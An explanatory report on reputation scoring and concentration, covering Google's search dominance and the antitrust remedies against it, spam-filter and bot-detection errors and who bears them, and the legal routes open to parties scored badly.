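Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal search records to estimate how more data would affect its results. They predict that with Google's data, Bing would raise the share of results that people click from 23.5 to 24.8 percent, and that each doubling of the data would produce a similar small gain. They call this the most speculative part of their work because it rests on strong assumptions.

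These findings are compatible because a search engine the size of Cliqz has so little data on rare searches that more would help it a good deal, while Bing already has enough that Google's much larger supply would add little. Google's data advantage therefore seems to protect it more from new entrants than from its largest competitor.

### What concentrated search?

Vaheesan (2026) grants in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that Google first captured the market with a better search engine, although he wants much tougher measures against the company and works for a group that backed the government in court. Google handled 80 percent of American searches by 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020.

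The contracts are harder to assess. Google pays Apple, Android phone makers and browser companies to make it the default search engine. It spent $26.3 billion on this in 2021, about four times all its other search costs. The contracts cover half of American searches, and another 20 percent are made in copies of Google's Chrome browser that users downloaded themselves. Mehta ruled that the contracts were illegal because they denied competitors the users and data they needed. In July 2026 the EU's highest court upheld a €4.125 billion fine over similar agreements for Android phones, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

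The evidence on how much a default search engine matters is mixed. When Firefox made Yahoo its default in 2014, most users switched back to Google. Google is also the leading search engine on Windows computers, even though their built-in browser, Edge, defaults to Bing. But people who stay with Edge do 80 percent of their searches on Bing. Mehta concluded that a default has less power when the alternative is a famous company with a good product.

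Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, nearly all of whom used Google. When the researchers had Google users choose a search engine and helped them set it up, only 1.2 percent picked Bing. When the researchers offered Google users 10 dollars to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept using it after the payments ended. Most of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

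A different group was offered 10 dollars to make Bing their default search engine for two days. Two months later, 46 percent of those who accepted were still using it. Some preferred it, but 42 percent of those who kept it said they had forgotten to switch back or couldn't be bothered.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing's share would rise from 11 to 24 percent if users paid attention, could switch without effort and knew how good Bing was. Google would still have about three-quarters of the searches on the two engines. The estimate covers only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones, where Google's share of American searches is almost 95 percent. The researchers have ties to both companies. One has consulted for Google in litigation, three have worked at Microsoft Research, and Bing supplied data.

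Ranking quality therefore explains most of Google's lead, at least on desktop computers, while contracts and habit made the lead larger and more durable. These causes also reinforce each other. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that there was "no price that Microsoft could ever offer" to make Apple switch to Bing, because Bing wasn't as good. Bing was worse partly because it had few mobile users.

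Search is a stronger precedent than email or card payments for the claim that scoring creates dominant companies. People chose Google for its ranking, but they probably chose Gmail and Visa mainly for reasons other than scoring. Still, much of Google's ranking isn't reputation scoring. Searchers chose Google, and websites had to accept its rankings because the searchers were there.

### The American remedies

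The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) sets out what Google must change. Judge Mehta found that no competitor had taken market share from Google since the trial, though he thought AI chatbots might eventually do so.

| Proposed remedy | Mehta's decision |
|---|---|
| Ban exclusive contracts | Granted, and Google can't tie payments to keeping it in place for more than a year |
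| Ban payments for default placement | Refused, because it would hurt companies that depend on the money |
| Make Google sell Chrome | Refused |
| Share search index and user data with qualified competitors | Granted, with less data than the government wanted |
| Make Google show users a choice of search engines | Refused |
| Give publishers more say over how Google uses their content | Refused |
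| Ban Google from favoring its own services | Refused |

The judgment lasts six years, and both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that the government wants to end Google's revenue sharing with Apple and others. State enforcers argue that Google is otherwise "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google wants the monopoly ruling overturned and argues that competition on the merits is never illegal. The two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

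Allcott and colleagues' model suggests that the remedies Mehta granted may change little. It predicts small effects from data sharing, and also from a choice screen shown when a user first installs a browser. If every browser instead started with Bing and offered a choice only after some time, the model predicts that Google's share would fall by 15 percentage points and that users as a whole would be about as well off as before.

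### The European orders

The European Union's Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services above similar services from other companies. On July 23, 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, found that Google had broken this rule, fined it €460 million and gave it 60 days to comply.

The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) explains that Google put its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results at the top of the page or gave them richer images and filters, without giving competing services the same prominence. The document also covers a separate fine over Google's app store.

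Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, counts nine services in the full decision, including translation and games. The Commission asked whether each service was distinct from ordinary search, whether other companies offered something similar in the results, and whether Google favored its own service. For example, a search for "play solitaire" shows Google's own game above the websites that offer one. The fine equals 0.13 percent of the annual turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The finding does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that Google shows above its results.

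A week earlier, on July 16, the Commission had ordered Google to share search data on better terms. The decision specified how Google must meet an existing duty, but found no breach and imposed no fine. Google had been selling a dataset since March 2024, but it attracted almost no buyers, for reasons Rijo (2026) explains in *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*. To protect privacy, Google included a search only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. That removed nearly all the rare searches, where Klein and colleagues found extra data helps most. The data was also about four and a half months old on average when buyers got it.

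Google must now supply daily records with more precise locations, for up to five years and at a price based on its costs. AI chatbot providers can buy the data, though Google had tried to exclude them. Rare searches are more likely to reveal who typed them, so the Commission is relying on contracts and audits to protect users' privacy.

Google changed its European results page on September 8, 2026. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a new layout with one specialized search engine at the top, two more with fewer details below it, and then a row of hotels, airlines and restaurants without real-time prices. Google's algorithm still determines the order.

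Nick Fox, a Google senior vice-president, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and help online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. An unnamed Google official called the change the biggest drop in quality in the search engine's history. Stanciuc concedes that the warning may be fair, but every figure behind it comes from Google, and outsiders can't check them. Google also has an interest in making the order look harmful.

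Market share probably won't settle the question either. Allcott and colleagues paid people to use Bing and, for some of them, reversed the order of its ordinary results. These users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

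## How often scores are wrong and who bears the errors

A scorer can be right about almost everyone and still be wrong about most of the parties it refuses. It can also apply the same limit to every sender and still penalize small senders far more often than large ones. The next two examples illustrate this with invented numbers.

### Illustration: most flagged visitors are innocent

Suppose a website receives 1,000,000 requests and 1 percent of them are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

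| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Innocent | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 29,300 | 970,700 | 1,000,000 |

About 68 percent of the flagged requests are innocent. The detector seldom misjudges an innocent request, but innocent requests outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1, so its mistakes add up. The share of flags that are mistakes depends heavily on the proportion of abusive traffic, called the base rate. If half of the million requests were abusive, the same detector would flag 475,000 abusive requests and 10,000 innocent ones, and only about 2 percent of its flags would be mistakes.

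A company could therefore truthfully say either that it flags 2 percent of innocent visitors or that 68 percent of the visitors it flags are innocent. Readers of any published error rate need to know which kind it is.

### Illustration: small senders breach the limit by chance

Gmail's spam complaint limit is 0.3 percent. If each recipient of a newsletter has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting it as spam, whoever sends it, then every sender deserves to stay under the limit.

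| Messages in a day | Expected complaints | Complaints that reach the limit | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 1 | 33% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 15 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | Almost none |

The smallest sender stays under the limit only if nobody complains. The chance of that is 0.998 to the power of 200, or 67 percent. If it had to stay under the limit for seven days in a row, as Google requires of bulk senders who want help with delivery, it would succeed about 6 percent of the time. A sender of 5,000 messages a day would succeed slightly more than half the time.

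A scorer can reduce the problem by measuring over a longer period. With a 14-day average, which Google uses for political committees, the small sender's chance of reaching the limit falls to about 11 percent. Visa avoids the problem for small shops by requiring a minimum number of cases. Google may also correct for small numbers in ways it hasn't explained, so the example doesn't show how Gmail treats small senders.

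### Political mail in the spam folder

To count wrong decisions, a researcher has to know the right ones. One approach is to subscribe to mailing lists and check which messages go to the spam folder, since a message that someone asked for arguably doesn't belong there. Several groups have tried this with emails from American political campaigns.

For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo and subscribed them to the mailing lists of two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020. In accounts they left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican mail and 8.2 percent of Democratic mail to spam. Outlook sent 75.4 percent of Republican mail and 95.8 percent of Democratic mail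 to spam. Yahoo also sent a larger share of Democratic mail to spam, by 14 percentage points.

Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points when the researchers compared only messages that were similar in topic or in features such as length, number of links and use of capital letters. But the researchers did not match senders by their past records. The only sender trait they considered was the address of the sending server, which they left out because most campaigns used the same kind of large marketing service. Complaint history and the quality of a campaign's mailing list, which weigh heavily in reputation scoring, could therefore explain much of the gap. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam, and they had no reason to think the companies meant to favor a party.

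Google told Axios, for its article *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022), that political affiliation does not affect how Gmail classifies mail. Microsoft conceded that its filters occasionally catch messages people want.

Users could correct Gmail's spam filtering, but only with some effort. Opening the messages made almost no difference. When the researchers repeatedly moved everything from the spam folder to the inbox, Gmail's spam rate for Republican mail fell to about 5 percent. The same actions hardly changed the filtering in Outlook and Yahoo.

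Newer tests provide weaker evidence. In *US Email Politics*, Phillips and Brandl collected 4,161 campaign messages from accounts at seven providers in March 2024, and 11.3 percent went to spam. Gmail filtered 4.7 percent of Democratic mail and 10.6 percent of Republican mail, a much smaller gap than in 2020. But the sample included only 917 Republican messages. If these were spread evenly across the providers, Gmail sent only about 14 of them to spam. The page, on a commercial site that reviews email software, also gives inconsistent totals. Yahoo filtered more Democratic mail in 2020 but more Republican mail in 2024. Changes in how campaigns send mail explain that reversal more easily than a provider's fixed political preference does.

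A 2026 test by a Republican group, Inbox.GOP, found a larger gap. Townhall's *This New Study Indicates That Big Tech Is Suppressing GOP Voter Engagement* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Democratic and 46 percent of Republican messages reached the inbox over 90 days. The group examined more than 12,000 messages, but the article includes little detail about how the group chose them.

Spam-trap data suggest another explanation. In one week of July 2025, mail from the Republican fundraising platform WinRed hit an Estonian company's traps almost four times as often as mail from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue, according to the cybercrime news site Krebs on Security (2025). The head of the blocklist SURBL said his traps showed the same pattern and blamed the senders' mailing lists. These counts aren't adjusted for the number of messages sent, so part of the difference may be due to volume.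 A federal judge dismissed the Republican National Committee's lawsuit over the filtering, and The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes him calling its claims "pure speculation".

Political parties can at least pay for tests and hire lawyers. IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions* describes OutVoice, a four-person firm whose mail went to spam, sometimes with phishing warnings. One of the four, Diao, knew of no remedy except a Google form, which he compared to "screaming into the void". This is one anecdote, and the article's broader figures come from companies that sell help with the problem. They include a Mailgun survey in which 48 percent of senders said they struggle to stay out of spam.

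### Addresses that many people share

Blocklists and website defenses often score IP addresses, but many people can share one address. IPv4 addresses, the older kind, ran short years ago, so internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues studied a sample of Cloudflare's traffic from one day in February 2025 and found that 5 percent of the addresses sent 55 percent of the requests that Cloudflare judged to come from people.

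*Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists and found shared or reassigned addresses on 53 to 60 percent of them. A listing could affect as many as 78 legitimate users and last as long as 44 days. In a survey of 65 network operators, described in APNIC's *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), 59 percent used blocklists to block traffic outright, and 35 percent used them to send suspicious traffic for closer inspection.

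Large organizations end up on blocklists too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *HADES Attack* that up to 77 percent of the outgoing mail servers of popular websites had been on a blocklist at some time. Many of these listings may have been deserved, since a service with millions of users will have some spammers among them. A company with many servers can send its mail from another one while it fixes the problem, but a company with only one server can't.

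Shared addresses also cause trouble on the web. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, who write for Cloudflare, uses the company's data to compare addresses that internet providers share among customers with addresses that serve a single customer. On average, Cloudflare's bot scores labeled 7 percent of requests from a shared address as automated, against 13.1 percent from a single-customer address. Yet websites using Cloudflare limited the traffic of shared addresses three times as often. The likely cause is the websites' own rules rather than Cloudflare's scores. The rules count requests per address, so many ordinary people sharing an address look like one very busy visitor.

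Giotsas and Fayed expect the burden to fall mainly on poorer countries, especially in Africa and parts of Asia, which joined the internet after North America and Europe had taken most of the addresses. But Habib and colleagues, who include Fayed, found no obvious pattern that predicts where traffic concentrates on a few addresses, and suggest that the link to a country's historical supply of addresses may be a misconception. Their data exclude every visitor that Cloudflare's detector classified as a bot, including any misclassified humans.

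### Visitors mistaken for bots

In *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan and colleagues measured how often bot detection rules wrongly flag real users. They bought traffic from 20 services that sell bots and wrote rules to catch browsers that report inconsistent details, such as a time zone that doesn't match the visitor's location. The rules correctly cleared 96.84 percent of requests from real users and wrongly flagged the other 3.16 percent. Using that rate instead of 2 percent in the illustration of a million requests raises the innocent share of flagged requests from 68 to 77 percent.

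The average does not show which users make up the 3 percent. In separate tests, the rules flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with a popular ad blocker, but they flagged every request from Tor, a browser that conceals its user's location. Castle, which sells bot detection, says such errors can reinforce themselves. When a scoring service wrongly labels privacy-tool users as bots and trains its next model on those labels, the new model rates them as more suspicious.

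Vendors quote much lower rates. According to AIMultiple, a technology review site, the bot-detection company DataDome claims its own false positive rate is under 0.01 percent. This is explained as fewer than one human seeing a challenge for every 10,000 served, which could mean one in 10,000 humans or one in 10,000 challenges. In Venugopalan's test, DataDome caught only about 55 percent of the requests from the bot services. Those services specialize in evasion, but a detector that lets many bots through can more easily avoid flagging humans.

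A website can lose a visitor who is wrongly flagged, even if the flag leads only to a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In a survey reported in *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024), people who failed a puzzle once often left the page.

The best independent evidence on how often harmless software is blocked comes from researchers' own crawlers. For *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026), Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann visited the 10,000 most popular websites with four automated browser setups. Headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window, was blocked on 15.2 percent of sites, compared with about 7 percent for the other three setups. They attribute 82 percent of the blocks to bot detection. Blocking was most common on sites served through Cloudflare, at 37 percent, and Akamai, at 26 percent.

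The blocked visitors really were machines, which a website may refuse, so these aren't false positives in the usual sense. But the crawlers were doing no harm, and most of the extra blocks had nothing to do with their conduct. Headless Chromium identifies itself in its headers, the descriptive lines a browser sends with each request. Gundelach and colleagues found that the headers alone caused 75 percent of the blocks that only headless Chromium met. An automated browser that disguised its headers would have avoided most of these blocks, so the defenses are hardest on software that identifies itself accurately.

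### Refused cards

The figures that payment companies publish on wrongly declined cards are hard to interpret because they often omit the starting rate or what the percentage is a share of. *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025) repeats two of them. Mastercard says that clients of its Decision Intelligence scoring have 30 percent fewer false declines, which could mean a fall from 10 percent of genuine payments to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.7. PayPal claims a false positive rate below 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of genuine payments, a shop where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent could refuse up to about 50 genuine payments for each fraudulent one. If it means 5 percent of refused payments, more than 95 percent of the payments PayPal refuses are fraudulent. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither is a substitute for an independently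 measured error rate.

Even if fraud probabilities were perfectly accurate, banks and shops would refuse many genuine payments because their cutoffs are low. Of 1,000 payments at the issuing bank's cutoff of 1.8 percent, 982 would be genuine. The bank loses only a small fee on each genuine payment it refuses, while the shop loses the sale and perhaps the customer. A better model would put fewer genuine payments near the cutoff, but the bank would still lose little by refusing one.

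### Websites that lose their visitors

A card payment is either genuine or fraudulent, but nobody can say for certain what rank a web page deserves. When Google demotes one site, others move up, so an unfair demotion benefits sites that have no reason to complain.

Many owners of small websites blamed Google's 2023 and 2024 ranking updates for lost visitors. Traffic figures can confirm the loss, but they can't show that Google misjudged the site, and often can't show that ranking was the cause. According to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), visits to news publishers from search held steady until May 2024 and then fell. Google introduced AI Overviews that month and a major ranking update in August, so the effects overlap. News publishers are also a poor proxy for small independent sites.

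*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey in which premium publishers reported a median 10 percent fall in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025. It also reports that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for the loss of 70 percent of its advertising revenue, and that the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell 90 percent. The publishers attribute these losses to readers who get their answer without clicking, not to a bad score.

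In a fairer test, people would compare the sites that an update demoted with the sites that replaced them, without knowing which were which. Klein and colleagues collected blind ratings of whole pages of results, so their ratings don't show how often a good site was demoted.

### Would less filtering be better?

Companies that filter can reply that honest parties, including small ones, would suffer more without filtering. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) gives an idea of how much spam filters stop. It examines spam sent through residential proxies, services that route their customers' traffic through other people's home connections. Receiving servers ended 36 percent of the spam connections before the opening greeting and another 40 percent before the spammer could name a recipient. They then rejected 76 percent of the messages that got past those stages. Roughly 6 percent of connections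 ended in a delivered message, and those still carried spam to 939,679 recipients.

Of the failures the researchers could explain, 30 percent came from IP address blocklists, which are based on reputation, and 69 percent came from content rules. Spammers use home connections because those addresses have good records, and this puts the homeowners' reputations at risk.

In the illustration of a million requests, the detector stops 9,500 abusive requests but wrongly refuses 19,800 others. It does more good than harm if an abusive request does more than about twice the damage of a wrong refusal. An attempt to break into someone's account easily meets that threshold, but a program that reads a public page probably doesn't. The website, however, decides mostly on its own losses, and a refused visitor's loss counts only to the extent that the visitor was a customer.

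### Borrowed reputation

Small parties can often avoid being scored only on their own records. A shop can send its newsletter through a service such as Mailgun, take cards through Stripe or sell through a marketplace, and receivers then judge it partly by the larger company's record.

Email reputation systems work well, at least for getting messages accepted. Postmastery's *Delivery Benchmark Q4 2024* (2025) reports that Google accepted 99.4 percent of messages, and Outlook and Yahoo 99.8 percent, though accepted messages can still go to the spam folder. An earlier edition from the same email consultancy, *Email Delivery Benchmark Q1 2024* (2024), describes a sample of over 6 billion messages, mainly from professional sending services to people who had agreed to receive them.

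Pooling also reduces the errors that come from small numbers. A newsletter that sends 200 messages a day would reach the 0.3 percent limit by chance on 33 percent of days. Ten such newsletters sharing one record would reach it on 21 percent of days, and 250 of them, sending 50,000 messages a day in total, would almost never reach it by chance.

Borrowing a larger service's reputation gives only limited protection. Over 80 percent of each party's campaign mail in the North Carolina State data went through four marketing services, and two of them, Amazon's and Mailgun, served both parties. Gmail still treated the parties' mail very differently, so it was evidently not judging senders by their service alone. Borrowers also depend on one another. On itch.io, for example, some sellers' adult games put other sellers' payouts at risk.

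Borrowing reputation probably does add to concentration, because it gives small parties a reason to stop running their own servers and merchant accounts. The lender also becomes another private party that decides whom to admit. But a pool of 250 newsletters is nearly as safe as a pool of 5,000, so on safety grounds there is room for many medium-sized lenders.

Other evidence of concentration reveals little about its cause. Habib and colleagues found that five companies host about 66 percent of the domains ending in .com, .net and .org, but much of that is due to cheap hosting, the shortage of IP addresses and unused domains rather than reputation. Spamhaus is the clearest case of concentration among scorers. Li and colleagues identified 307,244 domains that use blocklists to reject mail, and over 90 percent of them rely on Spamhaus, which doesn't lend its reputation to anyone.

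When a business relies on another company's reputation, its ability to take its own record with it when it leaves matters more than the other company's size. A shop that sends newsletters from its own domain keeps that domain's record when it changes email services, but a seller who leaves a marketplace usually loses its ratings and has to build a new reputation.

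## What the law lets a badly scored party do

A merchant on Mastercard's MATCH list, or a publisher whose newsletter Gmail sends to spam, can ask the company responsible to reconsider. If the company refuses, the law may still help, depending mostly on who was scored. Individuals have more rights than companies, and a scorer's customers have more than non-customers it scores.

| Route | Who may use it | What the scorer or receiver must disclose |
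|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit in an American court | Anyone with a recognized legal claim | Nothing, unless the case reaches the exchange of evidence |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Individuals | The file, the agency behind a refusal, and the main factors in a credit score |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Individuals | Their personal data, and how an automated decision used it |
| Digital Services Act (EU) | Users of hosting services and online platforms | The reasons for removing or demoting content or suspending an account |
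| Platform-to-Business Regulation (EU) | Businesses that reach consumers through platforms or search engines | The reasons for a restriction (platforms) and the main ranking factors (both) |
| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Business users of a few designated companies, mostly through the regulator | General conditions of access, including a way to settle disputes |
| Account closure rules (UK) | Customers of banks and payment companies | A specific reason, normally 90 days ahead |

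### American courts

In 2006 the email marketing firm e360 Insight sued Spamhaus for listing its addresses, alleging defamation and interference with its business. Spamhaus, based in Britain, answered the suit, then withdrew its answer and accepted a default judgment. The trial court awarded e360 $11,715,000 and issued an injunction. According to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007), the appeals court let the default stand on procedural grounds but threw out the damages and the injunction, because an affidavit from e360 was not enough to prove its losses.

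According to Justia's *e360 Insight, Inc. v. Spamhaus Project* (2011), the trial court awarded $27,002 on its second attempt. The appeals court rejected that award too and reduced it to three dollars. In *Seventh Circuit Awards e360 a Whopping $3 in Damages Against Spamhaus*, Balasubramani quotes Judge Richard Posner telling e360's lawyer that a "fly-by-night, nothing company" could not walk into court and claim to have lost $130 million. By then e360 had gone out of business. Because Spamhaus had defaulted, no court decided whether the listings were fair.

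A filter operator that defends itself in court can invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, part of which protects online services from liability for restricting, in good faith, material they consider "otherwise objectionable". The Republican National Committee (RNC) tested this protection when it sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had sent the party's mail to spam for a short period each month from February to September of that year.

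The trial judge at first applied the immunity, in a ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. The RNC then also alleged that the diversions had stopped once it sued and that its complaint rate had been within Google's suggested limits. Goldman, a law professor, explains in *Court Blows Up Gmail's Section 230 Protection* that in 2024 the judge found these allegations enough to make bad faith plausible at an early stage, so the immunity did not end the case. The judge still dismissed it because the RNC had no valid claim under California law. Goldman approves of the outcome but worries that any spammer can now invent a claim of bad faith and force a filter's operator into costly litigation.

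The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in January 2026 without ruling on the immunity. *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026) sets no precedent, but its reasoning would apply to most badly scored senders. Filtering is a service that Google provides to Gmail's users, and the RNC was not one of them. Google therefore did not owe it the duties that a carrier owes its passengers, and the RNC could not sue as a mistreated customer under California's civil rights law. The judges also thought a duty of care toward senders might deter useful spam filtering. They refused an injunction because, by the RNC's own account, the problem had stopped.

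A scorer's paying customers can at least rely on a contract, but an email sender has no contract with Gmail and usually none with the blocklists its recipients use.

### Credit reports

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gives Americans rights against another group of private scorers, the agencies that record how people repay their debts. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so, name the agency and give them the score it used. The person can get their file for free and dispute any entry. The agency normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete whatever it finds inaccurate or can't verify. Most bad entries expire after seven years. People can sue for damages.

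The act covers more than loans. Certegy and TeleCheck advised shops on whether to accept a customer's check. Each agreed to pay $3.5 million, Certegy in 2013 and TeleCheck in 2014, to settle Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that included mishandling disputes. Their business was close to what Stripe now does for card payments, except that they reported on identified people.

For a 2012 report to Congress, FTC researchers also measured the errors by helping 1,001 people check their credit reports from the three national agencies. About 26 percent found an error that could matter, and about 21 percent got at least one report changed after a dispute. The score changed for 13 percent, and for 5 percent it improved enough to put them in a better risk category, which can mean a cheaper loan. The FTC later asked 121 people whose disputes had not been fully resolved, and 84 still believed that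 something on their reports was wrong.

Disputes correct many errors in credit files, though agencies don't always investigate them properly. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax to pay $15 million over its handling of disputes. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives people the right to dispute, hasn't reduced concentration, and Equifax, Experian and TransUnion still dominate the market. A concentrated scoring business can still let people challenge its records, but in this case it took a statute. The act protects only individuals, so a company with a false entry in its credit file can't use these rights.

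### European rulings on automated scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Scorers used to argue that the bank or shop made the decision, not them. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it declined to say much, citing trade secrecy.

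The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, it reasoned, people would have no way to get an explanation, because the scorer wouldn't owe them one and the lender wouldn't have one to give. The same problem arises wherever one party produces a score and another receives it. Where the rule applies, a company may make such decisions only on limited grounds, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented, and the person can usually demand a human review and contest the result.

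In February 2025 the court ruled on how much a scorer must explain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to know which of their personal data the scorer had used and how. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a copy of the algorithm would not, because hardly anyone could understand it. If the scorer claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

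A sole trader can use these rights for data about himself, but a limited company can't use them, even if its domain has a bad reputation. The decision must also be significant enough for the rights to apply, and sending a message to a spam folder usually isn't.

### Platforms and their business users

Under the Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service that removes or demotes a user's content, cuts off their payments or suspends their account must tell them why and whether it used automation. Larger platforms must also run a free complaints system in which software doesn't decide alone. Users can take unresolved disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions don't bind the platforms.

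Users challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaints systems in roughly the law's first two years, by the European Commission's count, and platforms reversed about 30 percent of them. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the outside bodies, received almost 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025 and issued more than 1,500 decisions, over three-quarters of them in the user's favor. Many of those decisions were defaults, where the platform had not supplied the disputed content. People appeal mostly when they think they have been wronged, so neither share measures the error rate of moderation as a whole. Still, without these complaints, tens of millions of mistakes would have stood.

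The act does little for email senders, because private mail isn't content that a platform publishes. It also lets services restrict "deceptive high-volume commercial content", meaning spam, without giving reasons.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 fills part of the gap for companies. A marketplace must give a seller reasons for restricting or suspending its account, and 30 days' notice before terminating it. All but small platforms must have a complaints system and name mediators. Search engines must publish the main factors behind their rankings, but the law doesn't require them to tell a website why it was demoted. The Commission's 2023 review found patchy compliance and low awareness among the businesses the law protects.

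In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, arguing that newer acts overlap with it. The proposal would keep some provisions in force until 2032, including the rules on giving reasons for restrictions and handling complaints. The regulation remains law until a repeal takes effect, but sellers would eventually lose a right that the Digital Services Act only partly replaces.

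### Closed accounts

When a bank or payment company closes an account, it can do more damage than a bad score. President Trump's executive order of August 2025 on "fair banking" told regulators to stop treating "reputation risk" as a reason for banks to drop lawful customers, and to look for banks that had dropped people over politics or religion. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, reported that nine of the largest had restricted lawful industries, including firearms, oil and adult entertainment.

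These measures act on banks through their supervisors and do not give customers a right to reasons or an appeal. A person refused an account because of a report from a specialist agency such as ChexSystems still has rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but a business does not.

In Britain, a payment company that ends an open-ended contract agreed on or after April 28, 2026 must normally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a reason specific enough for the customer to understand. It must also explain how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation for individuals and small businesses. There is an exception when the company suspects serious crime, which is a common reason for closing accounts.

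### How publishers got Google to change a penalty

European publishers have won the largest change to a scoring rule so far, but they needed a regulator to do it. The dispute is over what Google calls site reputation abuse and the search industry calls "parasite SEO". For example, a payday lender pays a respected website to host its page, which then ranks well because Google trusts the site. Google banned the practice in March 2024 and began penalizing sites by hand in May.

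At first a publisher could defend a section of third-party content by showing that its own editors supervised it. Google removed that exception in November 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate*) and began enforcing the policy in Europe in January 2025. News publishers relied on these sections for income because their advertising and subscription revenue was weak. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) cites a publisher that dropped its outside coupon supplier and brought the work in-house as soon as the policy appeared. Google penalized it anyway, and its voucher traffic never recovered. Publishers also didn't know how many freelancers they could use before Google would treat the work as third-party content.

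The German media company ActMeraki complained to the Commission in April 2025, and three European publishers' associations had made the same complaint. Their lawyer, Thomas Höppner, alleged that Google had a commercial motive, since it had launched its own coupon services right after penalizing its rivals. On November 13 the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give business users of its search engine fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions. The Commission can fine Google up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for a breach.

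Google replied the same day in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam* that the investigation was misguided and that a German court had already dismissed a similar claim, finding the policy valid and consistently applied. *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), a near-parody of Google's post by the publishers' group News Media Europe, argued that a newspaper selling a sponsored page was using its reputation to pay for journalism, not deceiving anybody. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the same newspaper might host a decent product guide and a bad casino page.

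In May 2026 Google offered changes, and the European Commission invited comments. In July the Commission fined Google €890 million for other breaches of the same act. On August 28 Google announced that from August 30 it would stop applying these manual penalties to results shown in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein).

Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time the section ranks on its own. Suppose a coupon page deserves 30 points on its merits but gets 70 because a famous newspaper hosts it. A manual penalty might push it down to 10 or remove it from search results. Separation would move it gradually toward 30. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, compares separation to withdrawing a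 subsidy and notes that for some pages the two measures may have much the same effect.

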